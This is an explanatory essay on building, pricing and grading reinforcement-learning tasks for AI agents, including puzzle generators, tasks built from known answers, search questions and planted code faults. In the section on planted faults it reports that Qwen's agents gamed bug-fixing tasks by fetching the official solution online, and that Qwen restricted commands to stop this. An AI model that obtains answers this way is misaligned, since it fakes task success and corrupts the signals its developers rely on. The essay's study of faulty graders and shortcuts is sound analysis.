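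Kourabi and Patel (2026) give the price of a website copy in *RL Environments and RL for Science* and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. If a copy is used for 300 tasks, it adds about $67 to the cost of each task at a price of $20,000, and $1,000 at a price of $300,000. A realistic website can therefore add more to the cost of a task than the task itself costs. Cheap copies are often a bad bargain, though. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that people tend to have an AI write the website, and the result is buggy and useless for training.

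Some researchers are making realistic settings easier to produce. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple, 2026) creates thousands of environments by recording real websites, so that an agent can use the stored versions, and by having a language model write more sites. Somebody still has to decide what counts as success in these environments.

### How buying and filtering favour simple tasks

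Reinforcement learning needs far more tasks than people usually write by hand. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* puts a typical set of hand-written agent tasks at a few dozen to a few hundred, which is enough to test a model but not to train one. Buying 3,200 tasks, the number used in the WEAVE training run, would cost between $640,000 and $6.4 million at the prices above. A working puzzle generator can produce another 3,200 puzzles for almost nothing.

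Buyers can also count tasks much more easily than they can judge them. Somebody has to study attempts at a task to discover that its grader passes incorrect solutions. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks, and one worried about contractors who have a language model do the work. Paying by the task, like the homeowner's bonus for punctuality, rewards the part of the job that the buyer can measure. Reputation limits the damage, because most of these suppliers concentrate on one to three customers, according to Kourabi and Patel, and selling one of them a bad batch is risky.

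Filters then remove many of the realistic tasks that remain. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project reduced 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 coding tasks, fewer than 5%. Each pull request had to include an adequate description of the problem, affect more than one file, and add or change tests, since the grader runs those tests. A redesign that makes a settings page less confusing may come with no tests, in which case it is excluded. The filter favours changes that a program can check rather than small changes in general, since it also rejects those confined to one file.

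Requiring graders to agree also favors simple tasks. Suppose three reviewers judge an attempt independently, and the builder drops the task unless all three give the same verdict. If each reviewer has a 98% chance of reaching the usual verdict on a leap-day fix, all three agree 94% of the time. If the chance is 75% for an office-move plan, they agree 44% of the time. A set that began with equal numbers of each would end up with 68% bug fixes. These percentages are invented, but METR's study of maintainers found plenty of disagreement about real work. Builders have good reason to use such filters, but the remaining tasks are simpler than the work they came from.

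Filters on the pass rate remove tasks that are trivial to do, but not those that are trivial only to check. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. A hard puzzle with a one-line check meets both conditions.

### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Mechanize, a company that sells software tasks to AI laboratories, argues that cheap tasks are a false economy. In August 2025, its founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing a laboratory would soon spend on each task:

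500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's life

The 500,000-token figure was a forecast. Attempts at the most advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, and their length was growing about fivefold a year. The $15 was the retail price of output from xAI's Grok 4, a stand-in for the income a laboratory gives up when it uses its computers for training. The figure of 64 attempts came from DeepSeek-R1. Erdil and colleagues assumed five reuses, which they considered conservative.

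They argue that good tasks and computing power are worth much more together than apart, so pairing a $100 task with $2,400 of computing wastes much of the computing. By their estimate, laboratories should already have been spending about $500 per task, and would be spending a few thousand dollars within about a year. They also predicted that laboratories would move from tasks that programs generate to tasks that full-time experts build.

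The total depends heavily on its inputs. With 16 attempts per task, the number Xiaomi's researchers used, it falls to $600, and to $200 if the laboratory also pays only a third of the retail price for computing. A puzzle that takes 5,000 tokens per attempt would use only $24 of computing even under the original assumptions, so there is little reason to spend thousands of dollars writing it. A laboratory could still waste a lot of money on millions of such puzzles if the model learned little from them, but the calculation doesn't estimate how much a model learns from either kind of task.

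The argument also doesn't establish the right ratio of spending on tasks to spending on computing. Spending almost nothing on tasks is a mistake if quality matters, but that doesn't mean a laboratory should spend as much on a task as on the computing it uses. Mechanize would profit if laboratories believed they should spend that much.

The evidence from 2026 supports only part of the forecast. Barber and Denain found a range of $200 to $2,000 a task, which is mostly below "a few thousand dollars", though they did their interviews well before the end of the year. Mechanize's costs suggest that some tasks are more expensive. Its job advertisement, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, offers $300,000 a year for an entry-level post. At $2,000 a task, the new designer would have to finish 150 tasks a year to cover that salary, unless Mechanize sold the same tasks to several customers.

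Total spending on environments also appears to be far below spending on computing. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year, but Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates its actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year. It projects that this will grow three to five times into 2026. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. That figure covers much more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison is rough.

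Later news fits the prediction that demand for realism would grow. In October 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a start-up that builds simulated jobs for agents. That month, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reported that micro1 would spend the $1bn within 12 months, in search of "exceptions that require judgment". Neither deal shows the price of a finished task. Automatic production of tasks has also continued. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. The prediction was probably right about what buyers would want, but there is no good evidence yet that the typical task costs thousands of dollars or that laboratories have stopped using cheap ones.

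### Puzzles that get harder as the model improves

Simple tasks are useful for training because their graders make few mistakes, attempts are short, and a generator can supply new problems that the model cannot have memorised. Reasoning Gym, a 2025 collection of about 100 hand-written puzzle types, was an early example.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 puzzle environments whose difficulty adjusts to the model. Each has a question template, a program that generates problems, and a program that checks answers. The model must work everything out in writing, while the checker can run code. For example, the checker for sorting problems runs an ordinary sorting program and compares the results, and the one for sudoku tests the answer against the rules.

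Every environment has numbered difficulty levels. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0. The software tracks how often the model succeeds at the highest level it has reached, and adds the next level once accuracy there reaches 90% over enough attempts. It also drops the lowest level when the range becomes too wide. Without these adjustments, much of the computing would soon be wasted, because at 90% accuracy all eight attempts in a group pass 43% of the time.

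Zeng and colleagues compared adjusting the difficulty during training with using fixed ranges of difficulty for sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered everything and stopped improving. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard to be useful. Adjusting the difficulty kept more of the problems useful and gave better results on 50 environments that the model had not trained on. Choosing a good fixed range by hand is impractical for hundreds of environments. After 400 updates on 256 environments, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments.

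RLVE raised a small model's average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing. This comparison favors RLVE because the model had already stopped improving much on the old data. In a fairer test, a different model scored about 2 points higher when trained on RLVE than when trained on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems that cost about $138,000 to build. The researchers wrote RLVE's 400 environments by hand, which they also describe as a substantial effort.

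Variety mattered as well as difficulty. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments respectively, and each increase improved results on 50 unseen environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from having more kinds of problem.

### Having a language model write the puzzles

Zeng and colleagues also tried having language models create the environments, but struggled to get clear questions, reliable generators and robust checkers without human help. A few months later, He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, automated most of the process. They started with about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", after removing topics that rules could not easily check. For each keyword, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight environments in code, with five levels of difficulty. A judge model reviewed the code and the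 questions, and environments that failed could be revised once. Claude then attempted the problems, and the researchers kept only the 418 environments where its success rate fell significantly as difficulty rose.

The trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, improved on all four tests:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
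| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The gains on the first two tests need careful interpretation. Many of the keywords came from a language model that had been shown problems from BIG-Bench Hard, so the training targeted similar skills. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gain on that test shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8. On the harder version, always giving the most common answer scores 13.1%, only slightly less than the trained model. The mathematics results are better evidence that the puzzles taught something general, because the researchers supplied no mathematics training data and found little overlap with GSM8K.

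He and colleagues then varied the number of environments while keeping the total at about 16,000 problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, 400 environments gave a score of 75.2%, 100 gave 69.9%, and 25 gave 71.2%. The largest set was clearly the best, but scores did not rise steadily with the number of environments, and 25 were enough to produce more than half of the gain. The particular environments drawn may matter as much as their number.

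They also tested whether it helps to use code to compute or check answers. When Claude worked out the reference answers by reasoning, the trained model scored 68.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. It scored 74.9% when Claude wrote code to compute the answers and 75.2% when Claude wrote code to check them. On the harder version, the three methods were within half a point of each other. Code can correctly grade problems that its author could not reliably solve by reasoning, which is a large part of the appeal of these puzzles.

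### Easy, medium and hard tasks on the web

Web tasks are closer to the work that people want from agents. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) assembled nearly 300,000 of them, such as finding a product code on a manufacturer's site. A language model listed the facts that a successful attempt must establish, and the number of facts set the level: one to three for easy, four to six for medium, and seven or more for hard. Counting requirements in this way measures something closer to complexity than to difficulty. One hard task, with nine facts, is to find an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner and give details of the pianist, the prize, the date and the venue.

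About 80% of the tasks are easy. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different mixtures and tested it on 1,167 tasks from websites it had not seen in training. The supplement to *WebGym* gives each mixture's best score:

| Training tasks | Easy : medium : hard | Success on unseen websites |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.2% |
| Mostly medium and hard | 2 : 5 : 3 | 34.5% |
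| Only medium | 0 : 1 : 0 | 35.0% |
| Only easy | 1 : 0 : 0 | 36.9% |
| Mixed, as in the full set | 25 : 5 : 1 | 38.2% |

Training only on easy tasks worked better than focusing on harder ones. Bai and colleagues attribute this to variety, because the easy tasks are much more numerous and cover more websites, while a mixture with many hard tasks soon repeats tasks. With that mixture, performance began to fall after about 36,000 attempts. Removing half of the subject areas from the mixture cut the best score from 34.5% to 31.0%.

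The training method may also have favoured easy tasks. The model learned only from its successful attempts, so hard tasks that it rarely solved contributed little. A method that also used failed attempts might have made the hard tasks more useful.

The differences between mixtures are small. With 1,167 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and only the score for mostly medium and hard tasks averages two runs. The full mixture's lead over easy tasks alone could therefore be due to chance. The full mixture had a clearer advantage on medium test tasks, but the difference on hard ones was not significant. Limiting the number of steps in each attempt had a larger effect than adding harder tasks and raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%.

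### When simple tasks stop helping

Simple tasks help a model as long as it still fails some of them and new ones differ from those it has practised. Generators can keep raising the difficulty, so simple tasks can remain useful after a model masters the easier ones. Variety is harder to maintain, because a person or a model has to invent new kinds of problem. These experiments all used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 will master simple tasks sooner, so they probably benefit less from them.

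Making tasks harder also has limited value if the difficulty is the wrong kind. Sorting longer and longer lists without tools eventually becomes hard for any model, but an agent with a command line can run a sorting program. Lengthening the list doesn't add unstated requirements or a colleague who changes the plan halfway through. Zeng and colleagues leave work such as creative writing to future research, partly because it is unclear how to control its difficulty.

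A sensible training set would therefore contain many varied, cheap tasks and a smaller number of expensive ones for abilities the cheap ones don't teach. For example, an agent that plans office moves could use scheduling puzzles to practice fitting 40 people into rooms under a list of rules. But to teach it to ask where the personnel files will be kept overnight, a builder would have to pay for a task that rewards asking.

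## Building tasks backwards from a known answer

An integration puzzle is easy to grade because the program that writes it starts with the answer. Builders can make tasks for agents in the same way. They first fix an answer, or a set of conditions an answer must meet, and then write a request that requires the agent to search for it. The grader only has to compare the agent's result with that answer or those conditions.

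Task authors usually write the question first and then solve it to get a reference solution, so they are most likely to make mistakes on the hardest questions. Starting from a known answer removes the need to solve the question, but the author has to make sure that the question leads to that answer and not to another that is just as good.

| Kind of task | What the builder starts with | What the agent has to find | What the grader does |
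|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A database and a set of rules | A plan that obeys the rules | Tests the plan against each rule |
| Office question | Records and a calculation | Which records to use and what to calculate | Compares the result with the stored one |
| Web search | An obscure fact | The person, place or thing that fits the clues | Compares names |
| Code repair | Working code | The line that somebody broke | Runs the project's tests |

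### Planning a trip

DeepSeek (2025) made planning tasks this way to train its V3.2 model, which came out in December 2025. A language model did the building:

1. It took a category, such as planning a trip, collected data from the internet and stored the data in a database.
2. It wrote tools, which are small functions that an agent can call to query the database.
3. It proposed a simple task, together with one Python function that solves the task and another that checks a solution.
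4. It ran the solution through the check. If the solution failed, it changed one function or the other until they agreed.
5. It made the task harder, updated both functions, and added tools if the existing ones were not enough.

The solving function may call the tools and process their output, but it cannot read the database directly. If it succeeds, an agent with the same tools can succeed too. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on the tasks and kept those that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

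In DeepSeek's published example, a traveller wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, from 1 to 3 October 2025. The plan must name a city, a hotel, an attraction and two restaurants for each day. Nothing may appear twice, and every place must be in that day's city. The second day also has a budget, which depends on the hotel:

| Hotel price on day 2 | Restaurants | Attraction ticket |
|---|---|---|
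| 800 yuan or more | Both rated at least 4.0, together under 350 yuan | Under 120 yuan |
| 500 to 800 yuan | At least one rated 4.0 or higher | Under 180 yuan |
| 200 to 500 yuan | At least one rated 3.2 or higher | No limit |

Suppose the database covers ten cities, each with 20 hotels, 20 attractions and 30 restaurants. The number of possible plans is then:

one day in one city: 20 × 20 × 30 × 29 = 348,000

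three days in different cities: 10 × 9 × 8 × 348,000³ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹

A computer trying a billion plans a second would need about 960 years to try them all. The agent also cannot see the whole database. For instance, one tool lists a city's restaurants, and another looks up a particular restaurant's details.

Checking a finished plan takes a fraction of a second. The program looks for repeats, confirms that three hotels, three attractions and six restaurants are in the right cities, and reads the price of the second day's hotel. It then needs at most five more numbers: the two restaurants' prices and ratings, and the ticket price. Any plan that obeys the rules passes, because the program doesn't compare it with a stored one. The builder's own solution only proves that such a plan exists.

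The number of possible plans exaggerates the difficulty, though. The first and third days have no budget, and an agent that books a cheap hotel for the second day avoids most of the rules there too. Success rates are a better measure. DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of its tasks. V3.2-Exp, the earlier model that DeepSeek had used to build them, succeeded 12% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 34%, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and GPT-5 62%. With only 50 tasks, these figures could be off by several points, and current models would do better. Because V3.2-Exp added difficulty in small steps and only had to repair a working solution at each one, it could help write tasks that it usually failed.

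Agreement between the two functions shows only that the check accepts one solution, not that it rejects bad ones. A model that has misread its own request can also make the same mistake in both functions. The request itself can be ambiguous. In the example, a hotel at exactly 500 yuan falls into both of the lower price bands, and it isn't clear whether the first night has to be in Hangzhou. The checking function has to use one interpretation, so it may fail an agent that reasonably chose another.

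The task also leaves out most of what makes a trip good. The tools report the weather and the transport between cities, but the request has no rule about either, so a plan with a long journey every day and an outdoor attraction in the rain could earn full reward. The traveller has already turned every preference into a rule, so the agent doesn't have to find out what the traveller enjoys or weigh a better hotel against a better dinner. Practice on such tasks may still be useful, and DeepSeek reports that this practice raised scores on other tests of tool use.

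### Difficulty that is only in the wording

When a language model tries to write a hard task in one go, it often writes an easy task in complicated words. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, call this difficulty "largely cosmetic", because models no stronger than the one that wrote the task can still solve it. For example, "the client whose enterprise commenced operations in the year preceding the present one" sounds harder to find than "the client founded last year", but an agent runs the same query for both.

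Leaving information out is different, provided that the agent has to do extra work to recover it. AutoGym, a system that Noronha and colleagues built at Amazon, sets the vagueness of each request on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their examples concerns a nursing course whose accreditor, ACEN, limits how many students may drop out:

| Vagueness | What the user asks | What the agent has to find out |
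|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | How attrition looks for the autumn 2025 cohort before ACEN's follow-up | The 15% limit, where the student records are, and how to calculate the rate |
| 0.6 | How attrition looks for the accreditation response | Also which cohort, which accreditor and which event |
| 0.9 | "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?" | Also that the question is about attrition |

When AutoGym removes a detail from the request, it records where the agent can find that detail in the environment, and later tests that it is still there. Each omission should therefore require the agent to search the environment, not just interpret vaguer wording.

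The vaguest version is still questionable, because being ready for an accreditor could just as well depend on staffing, exam results or paperwork. A new colleague would ask what the question meant, but AutoGym's agents have only the request and the records. The grader then rewards an agent for choosing the reading the builder had in mind.

### The procurement question

AutoGym first writes a blueprint that specifies which records determine the answer, how to calculate it, which other records should mislead the agent, and what the grader will check. It then fills the database to match.

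One blueprint concerns Marcus Caldwell, a fictional purchasing manager for metals at a manufacturer of precision parts. Caldwell doubts a recent report that the company's Asia-Pacific suppliers are fine and asks whether they are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The agent can query a delivery log with 800 rows and 13 columns, and a 200-row table of purchasing policies. It has to work out that the question covers metals suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region during the third quarter of 2026, and that "the mark" is an on-time delivery target found in the policy table.

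AutoGym also plants four traps:

- Eight of the records list a supplier as Asia-Pacific, but another column shows that it moved to a different region during the quarter.
- Twelve records use "Precision Metals", a retired name for the category.
- Another policy sets a threshold of 85%, but for a different measure of performance.
- The log shows 50 rows at a time, so the 96 relevant records run on to a second page.

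AutoGym gets the reference answer by running the calculation on the finished database, since a number that the language model proposed while writing the blueprint might be wrong:

78 on-time deliveries ÷ 96 deliveries = 81.25%

The target is 90%, so the suppliers are missing it. The grader checks that the agent reports a rate within one percentage point of 81.25%, identifies the 90% target, and reaches the right conclusion.

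The conclusion alone would be a poor check. A coin toss would get it right half the time, and an agent that wrongly used a threshold of 85% would also get it right, because 81.25% is below that too. Checking the rate doesn't catch every mistake either. If an agent wrongly includes the eight records of suppliers that moved, and six or seven of those deliveries were on time, it gets 84 ÷ 104 = 80.8% or 85 ÷ 104 = 81.7%. Both are close enough to pass. If those deliveries were as likely to be on time as the others, the chance that six or seven of them were is about 63%.

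The grader therefore needs its further checks on whether the agent avoided each trap and how it worked. But these checks can also reject valid work. One requires the agent to apply the filters for category, region and quarter simultaneously, although applying them one after another gives the same 96 records. The trap with the retired name is also debatable, because a careful analyst might count those 12 deliveries if the company only renamed the category.

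The task ends just before the part of Caldwell's job that takes judgement. Once the suppliers have missed the target, somebody has to decide whether to warn them, replace them, or accept late deliveries because they charge less. Somebody also has to decide whether on-time delivery is the right measure, since it treats an hour's delay the same as a month's. The blueprint fixes the measure and the threshold, and the task requires only comparing the two.

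### Hard tasks and broken tasks

Noronha and colleagues compared AutoGym's tasks with expert-written tasks and with tasks from *Agent World Model* (2026), an earlier system for generating environments. All the tasks used the same seven tools for documents, spreadsheets, contacts and task lists. Each model attempted each task eight times. A task counted as hard if the average score was below 0.3 and easy if it was at least 0.8.

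| Task set | Tasks | Hard for Claude Opus 4.6 | Medium | Easy | Hard for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 300 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% | 40.0% |
| Agent World Model | 217 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 297 | 10.0% | 34.7% | 55.3% | 33.4% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 280 | 39.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% | 70.0% |

The harder settings, which use vaguer requests, more traps and more steps of reasoning, produced almost twice as high a share of hard tasks as the experts did. Because all three changed together, the comparison can't show how much of the difficulty came from vagueness.

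A model learns from a group of attempts at a task only if their scores differ, which is most likely on medium tasks, so hard tasks are not automatically the most useful for training. For Opus 4.6, the easier settings produced about 103 medium tasks and the harder settings only 28. Which set would train it better depends on how many of the hard tasks it sometimes solved.

A task can also look hard because it is broken. AutoGym's harder settings produced 350 tasks, and about 200 of them (57%) were hard for Opus 4.6 before repairs. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, and about 109 of them were hard. Even if all 70 dropped tasks were hard, at least 20 others must have become easier once their faults were fixed. Selecting tasks only for low scores would have kept many of the faulty ones.

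Noronha and colleagues estimate that AutoGym generates 50 tasks for $100 to $200, or $2 to $4 each, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that laboratories pay for a task. This estimate excludes the cost of having people inspect every task that AutoGym kept in the comparison. The tasks are also less realistic in places. When a judge model rated the harder set, tool realism scored lowest, and the model flagged traps that did not fit naturally into their surroundings.

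### Starting from actions that work

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that starts with a sequence of actions. For each of more than 20 subject areas, the software has a map of the dependencies among over 60 tools. It picks a chain of tools, such as tools for finding a customer, opening an order and issuing a refund. It fills the database so that every call in the chain works, and generates a request that the chain fulfils.

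Meituan then makes the environment more complex by adding other tools and records. Careless additions cause false fails. If a new tool relies on payment records that don't exist, an agent that sensibly tries it gets an error and may lose the reward despite taking a correct approach. Meituan's software therefore adds a tool only when everything it depends on is already in place.

According to *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), methods like this are biased towards "happy paths", in which nothing goes wrong. If the builder starts with a sequence that succeeded, the customer always has enough money and the hotel always has a room. The agent gets little practice at explaining a refusal or finding an alternative.

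LOGIGEN starts with business rules instead, and builds them into the database so that it rejects any forbidden change. It sets up a situation close to a limit, such as a class with one free place. Two language models then act as a customer with a goal and an adviser who knows the rules. They try different actions, looking for other ways to reach the goal when the database rejects a change. The final state of the database becomes the reference solution, which the grader compares with the state the trained agent leaves.

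An agent can reach that state, because the two models did. But an exact comparison is fair only if the request allows a single outcome. Suppose the customer wants an aisle seat and the models happened to book 14C. Unless the request gives a reason to prefer 14C, an agent that books 15C has done equally good work but still fails. The grader ignores differences in timestamps and automatically generated identifiers, but it counts a different seat as a mismatch.

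LOGIGEN makes agents deal with conflicting aims to some extent. Its databases contain options with different advantages, and a simulated user states what the customer wants over the course of the conversation. The agent has to learn the customer's priorities and act on them, which the trip-planning task never requires. But the agent doesn't have to help a customer without clear priorities decide what they want.

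### Search questions written from an obscure fact

A builder can also take an obscure fact and write a question that describes its subject without naming it. Suppose a small museum opened in 1987 in a former sardine cannery. The question could be which museum opened in the late 1980s in a building that once processed fish, with further clues about the town and the founder. Finding the museum may take dozens of searches, but the grader only has to compare its name with the agent's answer.

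DeepSeek used 50,275 search tasks for V3.2, more than ten times as many as its planning tasks. One agent explored little-known subjects on the web and wrote questions about them. Several other agents, with different settings, tried to answer each question, and a further agent checked all the answers by searching. DeepSeek kept a question only if the stored answer was right and all the other answers were demonstrably wrong. This removed questions that any of the agents could answer, and questions for which an agent found a second valid answer.

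A second correct answer is a serious risk, because the grader would mark it wrong. The builder knows that the cannery museum fits the clues, but searching can't prove that no other museum does. Several systems look for other answers anyway. *Glasseek* (2026) includes a checker that searches for similar things that also satisfy the question, and *Bathys* (2026) has separate agents for difficulty and uniqueness. When Meituan's agents find another answer, they add facts about the original one and rewrite the question.

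Builders often make a draft harder by blurring its details. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) gives the example of changing "founded in 1949" to "founded in the late 1940s", which adds candidates from several more years. Another of its examples, changing "won the Nobel Prize twice" to "more than once", makes almost no difference, because the only extra candidate is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has won three times. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tests its blurred descriptions to make sure that neither a search engine nor a language model can identify the connection straight away.

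Many clues do not guarantee a long search. What matters is the shortest route to the answer, as Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, point out, and this may not be the route that the author had in mind. If one clue is enough to identify the museum, an agent can ignore the other nine. They describe four kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | How it could happen with the museum |
|---|---|
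| One clue is enough | Only one museum occupies a former sardine cannery |
| One page covers several clues | The museum's website gives its date, building and founder |
| The question contains something to search for | It names the founder |
| The model already knows | It read about the museum in its original training |

Such shortcuts can be hard to notice in long attempts. Deng and colleagues ran a strong agent on questions from OpenSeeker, an earlier public collection. Successful attempts used 50 searches and page visits on average, but the right answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. In 20% of these successful attempts, the agent named the answer before finding any page that contained it. The agent presumably spent much of its later effort checking an answer it already had.

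Deng and colleagues choose obscure subjects, spread the clues over different sources and leave out names. They then have a strong agent try to solve each draft question, and those it solves too quickly are rewritten. Rewriting raised the average number of searches and page visits for these questions from 29 to 56, and the answer appeared after 12 rounds instead of 5. Questions that the agent fails to solve may be too vague and need to be repaired to make them clearer. A manual audit found that only 72% of these had a unique answer before repair, compared with 90% afterwards. For the remaining 10%, a grader would sometimes reject a correct answer.

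Removing shortcuts seems to make the questions better for training. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of the same model, each on 3,000 recordings of successful searches. One version learned from questions in older collections and scored 60.7% on BrowseComp, a standard test of finding obscure information online. The other learned from the team's new questions and scored 63.9%. Both sets of recordings averaged 100 searches and page visits, so the length of the searches can't explain this modest gain.

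Models have become very good at such puzzles. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4% on BrowseComp in December 2025, or 67.6% when it could discard old search results to make room for new ones. Kimi K3 has since reached 91.2%.

Few people need to identify a museum from a set of clues. Someone choosing a museum for a school trip, or asking why small museums close, has a question with no single correct answer. An agent helping them has to decide which questions to pursue, what to do when sources disagree, and when the evidence is good enough. In a task built backwards from a known answer, these decisions have already been made. DeepSeek supplemented its search puzzles with more ordinary requests, partly to reflect how people use search, and graded those requests with rubrics.

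### Faults planted in working code

Working code is already a known answer, so a builder can break it to make a repair task. In a date library, for example, the builder might delete the rule that most century years are not leap years. The library then accepts 29 February 1900, and an existing test fails because it checks that this date raises an error. The agent gets the broken code and a bug report, and the tests show whether it has repaired the fault.

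*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) automated the creation of bug-fixing tasks by breaking code in 128 Python projects. A program made small random changes, such as removing a condition. Language models inserted mistakes on request, rewrote functions from their descriptions, sometimes incorrectly, or undid developers' past improvements. After each change, the software ran the project's tests and kept the fault only if at least one previously passing test failed. About half of the faults met this condition. A language model then wrote a bug report from the change and a failing test.

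The result was 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The price covers bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks, but reports for the rest would have added about $1,000, bringing the total to less than five cents a task. Most of the work is in setting up a project, which can then supply hundreds of faults. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model team, extended the method to more programming languages and made about 800,000 tasks for its Qwen3-Coder-Next model. The team also checked that undoing each change fixed the failing tests, and hid the test files that would have revealed the fault.

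The answer to a planted fault is often public, because the unbroken code is on the internet. While training on real bug fixes, Qwen's agents learned to fetch the official solution from the project's online copy. Qwen blocked commands that would access the project's own page rather than cutting off the network, which agents need to install software and read documentation.

Planted faults can also be too artificial. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on solutions to different kinds of fault. It did worst when a language model had inserted the faults on request, scoring 5.7% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 9.2% when the faults were made by undoing improvements, and 8.6% when they were made by random changes. The margins of error are around 1.5 to 2 points, so only the gap between 5.7% and the other scores means much. Real programmers rarely make mistakes on purpose. *BugPilot* (2025)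 imitates them more closely by having an agent add a feature and keeping the result if it happens to break an existing test.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, reversed 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 projects and used them to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to introduce similar faults into correct code. In a second version, the model describes the fault in words and another model writes it into the code. The table shows how often two models repaired the faults. Where several models had created faults by the same method, it gives the figures for those created by Qwen3.5-9B.

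| Origin of the fault | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 91.8% | 69.6% |
| Mistakes inserted on request | 77.8% | 40.2% |
| Mistakes made while rewriting code | 70.9% | 38.5% |
| Mistakes made while adding features | 58.6% | 37.9% |
| Reversed fixes | 48.5% | 31.7% |
| Reversed fixes, described first | 33.2% | 16.8% |

The real bugs may look easiest partly because models remember the solutions. Some of the synthetic tasks may be hard because they are flawed, as AutoGym's were before repair. For example, the bug report might leave out something that the tests require. Chen and colleagues asked three engineers which of two bugs, one synthetic and one real from SWE-bench Verified, they would be more likely to meet in real work. The engineers chose the synthetic bug 56% of the time for the first version and 61% for the second. Synthetic bugs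 can't really be more authentic than real ones, so this mostly suggests that the engineers could not tell them apart.

Even when the planted fault is realistic, the task covers only behaviour that somebody has already tested. A clumsy design that passes every test can't become such a task, and neither can a new feature, because it has no earlier version to restore. The agent also never has to decide what the program should do. Microsoft Excel, for example, deliberately treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet program. The maintainer of a date library that reads Excel files therefore has to choose between following the correct calendar and matching the user's spreadsheet. An agent repairing a planted fault in that library would only have to restore the behaviour that the existing tests check for.

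## Checking against existing software, simulated worlds and measured results

If the task were to rebuild Excel, the right way to treat 29 February 1900 would be whatever Excel does, and a grader could check this by running both programs on that date. Builders can also take a standard of success from other things that already exist or happen: a change that developers accepted, the records in a simulated application, a measurement, an event or a proof.

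### Rebuilding whole programs

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (June 2025) propose that laboratories train AI agents on a huge scale by having them rebuild existing software. They call this replication training. The agent gets a detailed specification and a working version of a program, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The founders suggest starting with small command-line tools for encryption and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

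The main attraction of existing software is the amount of work it offers for training. By their estimate, a person would need about six years to do the 600,000 mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, at five minutes each. Spending as much computing on reinforcement learning as on a leading model's original training would require tasks amounting to roughly 10,000 years of human work. Existing software contains far more work than that.

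Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests still take a lot of engineering, and that developers rarely need an exact copy of a program, except in jobs such as replacing an old system. They also doubt that a model trained this way would become good at management or at planning outside software. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if laboratories believe they need many more.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on this idea, with 200 programs ranging from small utilities to the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agent gets the program and its user documentation, but no source code or internet access. File permissions let it run the program but not read the machine code. Many requirements are therefore unstated, but the agent can discover them by running the program. For example, if the documentation doesn't cover empty files, the agent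 can give the program one and observe the result.

To write the tests, another agent runs the original program on many inputs and records what it prints, the files it creates and whether it reports an error. The researchers discard a test if the original program doesn't pass it every time, or if a dummy program passes it. This leaves 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. The rebuilt program can use any language and design, and it won't fail a test because its function names differ from the original's.

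Even hundreds of tests don't cover a whole program. The tests for jq, a tool for processing data, run 82% of its lines of code, and those for PHP run 62%. The developers' own tests cover similar shares. The grader also doesn't score how the new program is written, and models tended to put all the code in a single file with long functions, which would be hard to maintain.

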